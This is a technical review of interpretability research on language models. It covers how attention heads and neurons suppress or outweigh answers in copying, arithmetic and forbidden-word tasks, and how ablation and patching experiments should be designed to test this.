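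The test multiplies the attention a head already gives, so it would have little effect on a head that gave almost no attention to true statements. The heads must therefore attend to true statements to some extent even without the intervention.

General suppression is the better-supported account, and it fits other researchers' finding that head 10.7 lowers the correct name's score in the naming task. But the heads could still react more strongly to false statements than to true ones. The experiment used exaggerated attention, and Campregher and colleagues do not compare what the unmodified heads write in the two cases. Such a comparison would also have to match the cases on how strongly the model predicts the repeated word, since head 10.7 responds to that prediction. A true statement may trigger more suppression simply because memory and copying support the same word.

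Language models can also reduce confidence in a correct answer when the prompt contains no earlier statement to copy. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) studied prompts such as "The capital of France is" in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-2 7B. In the final layer, attention heads added support for frequent words and the MLP layer moved the prediction towards an average word, which reduced confidence in the correct answer. This resembles outweighing more than copy suppression, because the competing words gain support. It is still another reason not to assume that a model has judged an answer false when its late layers reduce confidence in it.

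The heads' roles also vary with the type of answer. In Pythia-6.9B, head 24.5 favoured the copied word when the answer was a location and the fact when it was a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it.

### Whether copying heads change their output

None of these experiments measured the copying heads again after removing the suppressing heads. In GPT-2 small, the order of the layers rules out upstream inhibition of the six main copying heads, but larger models have more opportunities for it. In Pythia-6.9B, head 17.28 promotes the factual answer, and head 19.31, two layers later, promotes copying for some types of answer. Removing head 17.28 could make head 19.31 attend more to the false answer. To test this, one could record head 19.31's attention and its direct write to the copied word, relative to an unrelated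 word of the same type, with and without head 17.28.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, give a reason to expect such changes. They analysed a two-layer model in which one head can both copy from the prompt and recall a fact. It recalls the fact when

exp(C₂) · C₄ > exp(C₁) · C₃

and copies otherwise. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy and to the subject of the fact, while C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it writes each answer. An earlier head supplies the signal that lets it find the word to copy. If one removes that earlier head, the later head stops copying and starts recalling the fact. A list of "copying heads" drawn up in the intact model would then be wrong for the ablated one.

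Heads in real models also change roles between prompts. Li and colleagues ranked heads in Gemma-2B by how strongly they favoured the prompt's answer when a single sentence stated a falsehood. Two of the top four favoured the stored fact when a coherent paragraph supported the same falsehood.

In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) tracked attention to the false answer directly in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They added multiples of a vector to the models' activations, without removing any heads. The vector was the average activation over prompts that mentioned the false answer in an unrelated sentence, minus the average over prompts that stated it as a fact about the subject.

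Adding 30 times this vector at the false answer's position raised Gemma2-2B's rate of correct answers on one dataset from near zero to 66%. Farahani and colleagues subtracted only three times the vector to induce copying where the models had ignored the prompt. They conclude that copying is easier to reactivate than to suppress, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' difficulty in promoting memorised capitals. But adding a large vector at the false answer changes the information that copying heads read. If the heads' attention then falls, this shows that the vector can block copying, but not that a component of the intact model normally does so.

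It is also uncertain whether GPT-2's division of labour holds in larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that clearly favoured copying but none that favoured the stored fact as strongly. Switching off the copying head, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the factual share only from 15% to 22%. Either more components are involved in this model, or direct logit attribution misses the important ones.

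In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated Yu and colleagues' behavioural experiments on 31 models, the largest being Qwen3-32B. Larger models tended to give more memorised answers, as in the original study. However, rewording the question changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points in the same model. In Pythia-2.8B, adding 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of copied answers from 29% to 93%.

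Fouilhé and colleagues tracked the two answers through the layers but did not ablate any heads. Across model families, the answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network, which narrows the search for suppressors. Their behavioural results also mean that an ablation in a larger model needs several wordings and a check that the model can give each fact without the false statement. With a single wording, the intact model might copy almost always or almost never, and either would make it hard to see what the suppressing heads do.

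## Heuristics and suppressors spread over many components

To check whether a heuristic's own activation changed, a researcher first needs to find the components that carry it out. In the naming task, three heads in GPT-2 small do most of the copying. Other heuristics involve hundreds of components with small effects, so someone who measures only a few could miss a change in the rest.

### Arithmetic as a sum of simple rules

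The best-studied example is arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave four models prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network work out the answer. The researchers split these layers into neurons, which are the individual numbers between an MLP layer's two matrices. Neuron n adds its activation hₙ times a fixed vector vₙ to the residual stream, so its direct write to the number t is

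hₙ · (vₙ · w(t)) / σ

About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the right answers when the researchers replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages.

Most of the important neurons follow a simple rule. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a particular digit, to a remainder after division, or to two equal operands. An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics". These rules differ from the copying of a repeated name in that none of them picks out an answer by itself. Together they make up the task circuit.

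Nikankin and colleagues tested this account with two ablation experiments. In one, they set all the neurons of a single rule to zero and compared accuracy on 100 prompts where the rule applies with accuracy on 100 where it does not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and for most rules it fell more on the prompts where the rule applies. Most answers stayed correct because several other rules still supported them.

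In the other experiment, they worked out which rules apply to a prompt and ablated the neurons that fit those rules best. This lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons that follow other rules. They repeated the test on checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to the end of training. At every checkpoint, ablating 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while ablating random sets of heuristic neurons lowered it far less.

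### Why this is a natural case of outweighing

A wrong answer can win without any release from inhibition. Suppose, for example, that the problem is 226 − 68, whose correct answer is 158. Three rules apply, and another neuron misfires, adding a little support for 168.

| | Adds to 158 | Adds to 168 | Adds to 258 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
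| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Misfiring neuron | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Total without the tens-digit rule | 4 | 4.5 | 2 |

Ablating the tens-digit neurons changes the answer from 158 to 168, although the total for 168 stays at 4.5. The wrong answer already had strong support because it satisfies most of the same rules as 158.

The model's natural errors are consistent with this explanation. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the correct answer. A stronger test would also measure how much they added in total to the wrong answer the model gave.

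Inhibition is still possible. Some neurons in the bag respond to one operand and write information for later neurons instead of raising particular answers, so ablating the tens-digit neurons could have made the misfiring neuron more active, which would be upstream inhibition. It would be output suppression if some of the ablated neurons had been lowering the logit of 168. The published experiments rule out neither. They measure accuracy, which does not show how any wrong answer's logit changed, and the automatic test measures only a neuron's effect on the correct answer's logit. The test would therefore not identify a neuron that mainly lowers nearby wrong numbers as a suppressor.

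The rules may also be less independent than the word "bag" suggests. Based on a small exploratory analysis, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes that many of them are fragments of circuits that handle one digit at a time. A neuron that seems to detect results with remainder 4 after division by 5 may instead be detecting a last digit of 4 or 9. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found something more organised in Llama 3.1 8B, where 28 neurons in one layer carry out a base-10 addition step that the model also uses for hours, months and weekdays. A neuron in a structured calculation could depend on the output of earlier ones, so researchers should measure whether its activation changes instead of assuming that it doesn't.

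### A forbidden answer in Llama 2

Suppressors can be just as widely distributed. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told a 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to complete sentences such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" truthfully in one word, without using a forbidden word. The model could answer "California" if the forbidden word was "Florida", but if the forbidden word was "California", the true answer became the wrong output. Here the heuristic is to name the known fact, and the task circuit is whatever makes the model obey the ban.

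Forbidding the true answer lowered its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. To find the components responsible, the researchers split the residual stream at the last position into 1,057 parts: the initial embedding, the outputs of 1,024 attention heads, and the outputs of 32 MLP layers. Let rᵢ be the output of component i when "Florida" is forbidden and rᵢ′ its output when "California" is forbidden. The component's score is

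score(i) = L(r − rᵢ + rᵢ′) − L(r)

where r is the sum of all the rᵢ, and L gives the logarithm (base 10) of the odds of "California" after the final normalisation and unembedding. A score of −1 means that changing this one output makes "California" ten times less likely, measured in odds.

The most important head, 18.9, had a score of about −0.37, which corresponds to cutting the odds by a factor of 2.3. The total effect was −3.05, a factor of about 1,100. The researchers ranked the components by score and swapped in the components' outputs one after another until they matched the total effect, which took 35 components (28 heads and 7 MLP layers). The 13B and 70B versions needed 36 and 34 components, respectively.

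Some of the 1,022 components outside the 35 also had an effect. Those at the bottom of the ranking raised the odds of "California" when it was forbidden, so the total of −3.05 is net of some opposing effects.

### What first-order patching leaves out

*Forbidden Facts* calls this method first-order patching because it ignores any effect that a component has through other components. Using recorded outputs from two runs, it replaces one component's output in the final sum with that component's output from the other run. It then recomputes only the normalisation and the logits, leaving the outputs of all other heads and MLP layers unchanged. The researchers chose this method to make the effects of separate components closer to additive.

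This method omits the responses through which upstream inhibition works. Suppose an MLP layer adds 4 to the logit of "California" when "Florida" is forbidden. When "California" is forbidden, an earlier head inhibits the layer, which then adds only 1. The head writes nothing to that logit directly, so first-order patching gives it a score near zero. The MLP layer gets a strongly negative score because its recorded output had already fallen. A suppressor whose contribution goes from 0 to −3 would get about the same score. The 35 components could therefore include some that promote the true answer but have been inhibited, and omit the components that inhibit them.

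Separate evidence suggests that many of the heads do suppress the word directly. The ten most important heads gave 19.6% of their attention to the forbidden word on average, compared with 0.86% for the remaining heads. When the researchers passed a token's embedding through these heads' value and output matrices, the result usually lowered that token's logit more than other tokens' logits. But head 31.27, also among the most important, gave the forbidden word only 0.04% of its attention. The researchers left the seven MLP layers for later work, so inhibited promoters are most likely among those.

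The suppressing heads also attended more to the forbidden word when it was the true answer than when it was irrelevant. Responsive suppression would produce this pattern, but so would heads that respond separately to the question. Ablating the components that retrieve the fact, while keeping the question unchanged, would help distinguish these explanations.

The suppressors can act on a word that isn't forbidden. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, Llama 2 gave "California" a probability of 96.3%. Describing the assistant as being "from California" lowered this to 17.7% and made "San Francisco" the top answer. Replacing the top suppressing head's output with its output from an ordinary prompt raised "California" to 37.3%, enough to put it first again. Changing one head can thus make the suppressed answer the top answer again without restoring most of its lost probability.

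### The same question in a newer model

A later experiment, in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), compares what components write with and without a ban on the expected word. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with one-word answers and sometimes forbade the expected word. On prompts where the model would otherwise give that word at least 80% of the time, it still used the word in 44% of samples when forbidden to.

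Rana added up the direct writes of attention and of the MLP layer in each layer. These are the averages in the last layer for the same group of prompts, with the ban in force:

| Outcome | Attention writes to the forbidden word | MLP layer writes to the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeys | −1.2 | +9.7 |
| Model uses the word | −0.8 | +12.4 |

Without the ban, the two groups of prompts had almost identical values. When the model obeys, attention therefore subtracts slightly more and the MLP layer adds 2.7 less. The larger MLP difference looks like upstream inhibition of the neurons that promote the word. But the layer contains thousands of neurons, and the same total could result if the promoting neurons stayed fully active while others began to subtract.

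Rana divides writes to the forbidden word by the scale of the residual stream in each run, which can differ between runs, and does not subtract writes to an unrelated word. The grouping also depends on the outcome, so some difference between the groups is inevitable.

Rana also replaced each attention layer's output, one layer at a time, with its value from the run without the ban. This changed the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.10 on average, so no single attention layer accounts for most of the effect. The remaining uncertainty is a reason to test the promoting neurons as a fixed group.

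### Testing a group of components

The forbidden-word task suits such a test because the researcher can make the ban irrelevant. Let C be the components that enforce the ban and H the components that promote the true answer. The measurement has four steps.

1. Find H on prompts that forbid an unrelated word, where C should be idle. Ablate C on these prompts to check that the answer hardly changes. The example with "from California" shows that this is not guaranteed.
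2. Fix the list of components in H before looking at new prompts. Choosing the components that grow most after C's ablation would almost guarantee an apparent release.
3. On new prompts that forbid the true answer, add up H's direct writes to that answer relative to similar words, with C intact and with C ablated.
4. Ablate C again while holding every component in H at its output from the intact run, and see whether the true answer still returns.

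For "California", the sum in the third step is

W = Σ rᵢ · (w(California) − w(other states)) / σ

where the sum covers the components in H, w(other states) is an average over several states, and σ has the same value in both runs.

Suppose ablating C raises W from 3 to 6 and moves "California" from 4 logits behind the best permitted answer to 2 logits ahead. If freezing H leaves "California" 1 logit behind, the growth of H accounts for 3 of the 6 logits gained, and the heuristic would not have returned without it.

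Freezing adds information that W cannot provide, because some neurons in H may work by activating later neurons and write little to "California" directly. Holding them at their intact outputs blocks that indirect route as well. The whole group has to be frozen together, because later members may respond to earlier ones.

Some tasks have no idle prompts. In arithmetic, the neurons that support 158 also support many wrong answers, so H and C overlap. One can instead measure how much each neuron writes to 168 and to 158 separately, ablate only the neurons that favour 158, and check whether the others write more to 168 than before.

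### How changes cancel in a sum

W can stay constant even when individual components in the group change. In this made-up group, two components write more after the ablation and two write less.

| Component | Write with C intact | Write with C ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.5 |
| Neuron B | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Neuron D | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Neuron E | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
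| Sum | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

C was inhibiting head A, whose write quadruples after the ablation. But the heuristic as a whole supports its answer as strongly as before, so at the group level it was only outweighed. Both descriptions are correct. Freezing only head A would lower the group's total direct write to 3.5, while freezing the whole group would not change it.

Researchers should therefore report increases and decreases separately. Summing absolute changes is risky because random noise makes the total positive even when nothing has changed. It is safer to average each component's change over many prompts and confirm its direction on new ones.

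Mixed groups occur in real models. In one experiment in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, OLMo 1B read where two people live and had to name the city of one of them. A search picked out five heads that appeared to form a circuit, and ablating them together lowered accuracy by 26.6 percentage points. When each head was ablated alone, accuracy fell by 6, 10 and 17 points for three of them, barely changed for one, and rose by 13 points for the other. In Pythia 1B, the five heads found by the same search were all harmful, and removing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%.

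Testing components individually is not enough either. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trained models further so that each task depended on fewer connections. Cutting all the connections of the naming circuit reduced median accuracy to 0.52, compared with 0.98 after cutting as many connections at random. Yet only 15% of the circuit's connections mattered when cut one at a time.

### When a group deserves its name

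A search always returns some set of components, so the researcher needs evidence that it is the right one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures. Faithfulness is the share of the model's score that remains when all components outside the set take their average values. Completeness is the share that remains when only the components in the set take their average values, so it should be close to zero. On a task of matching verbs to their subjects, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to the ideal on both. For H, the score would be how far the heuristic's answer leads an unrelated word.

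The search method can leave out the components that matter most here. To estimate importance quickly, Arora and colleagues treat attention weights as fixed. Their estimate therefore omits the effect of a component that acts only by changing where a later head attends, as GPT-2's S-Inhibition Heads do. Fast estimates can also miss neurons. A simple gradient-based ranking found 14 of the 15 known neurons for weekday questions but only 17 of the 28 for addition.

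Even a group that passes both measures may not be unique. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models copy a sequence of words. They extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections but generally worked on each other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search and keeping the connections that recur is therefore safer than relying on one run.

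As a check in the same study, Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and give a memorised answer after another. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the circuit search then found differences in both structure and function. If a supposed heuristic circuit and task circuit can perform each other's functions, there is little reason to treat them as competitors.

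A group of components should also be consistent across prompts and specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures both properties on six tasks in five models. It defines a task's circuit as the components that rank in the top 10% by estimated importance on at least half of the task's prompts. The table gives results for two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP.

| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
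|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's components that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% (EAP-IG), 78.4% (RelP) | 3.9% (EAP-IG), 4.5% (RelP) |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points (EAP-IG), 5.4 points (RelP) | 29.4 points (EAP-IG), 26.8 points (RelP) |

Groups of heads and whole layers recur from prompt to prompt, but they consist largely of components that every task needs. Ablating such a group may bring back a simple answer because the model has lost a general ability. Groups of neurons are more specific, but a fixed list contains few of the neurons that matter on any one prompt. The naming task was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

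For neurons, it may be better to keep the same selection rule across prompts than the same list. Nikankin and colleagues did this by classifying neurons in advance, then ablating those whose rules applied to a given prompt. Some sets of neurons do work across different kinds of prompt. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for neurons that Llama 3 8B uses for arithmetic whether it is written in symbols, as word problems or as Python code. When the model solved an addition or subtraction as code or as a word problem but got it wrong in symbols, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the correct run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors, while copying the activations of equally many random neurons corrected almost none.

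Comparison with random sets is essential, but a single set can mislead. In the sequence-continuation test on OLMo 1B described earlier, ablating the single random set lowered accuracy by 40.7 points. Over ten random sets, the average loss was 57.5 points, with a standard deviation of 18.1, so the selected heads stood out less than the single comparison suggested. In Pythia 1B, ablating random sets matched to another group of heads for this task changed accuracy by between −73 and +1 points. Random sets should match the group in layer, type and number of components. A group concentrated in the first layers needs further evidence because almost any damage there is harmful.

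*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* also reports a possible return of a heuristic that could be tested this way. In Pythia 1B on the naming task, ablating five heads that resemble Name Movers raised accuracy by 7 points, and ablating five that resemble S-Inhibition Heads lowered it by 33 points. Ablating both sets together lowered accuracy by 53 points and changed the average logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47, a slight preference for the repeated name. The ten-draw comparisons cover only the separate ablations. Matched random sets for the combined ablation would show whether the sign change is specific to these heads. One could then find the heads that copy the repeated name, add up their writes with and without the ablation, and freeze them to see whether the preference disappears.
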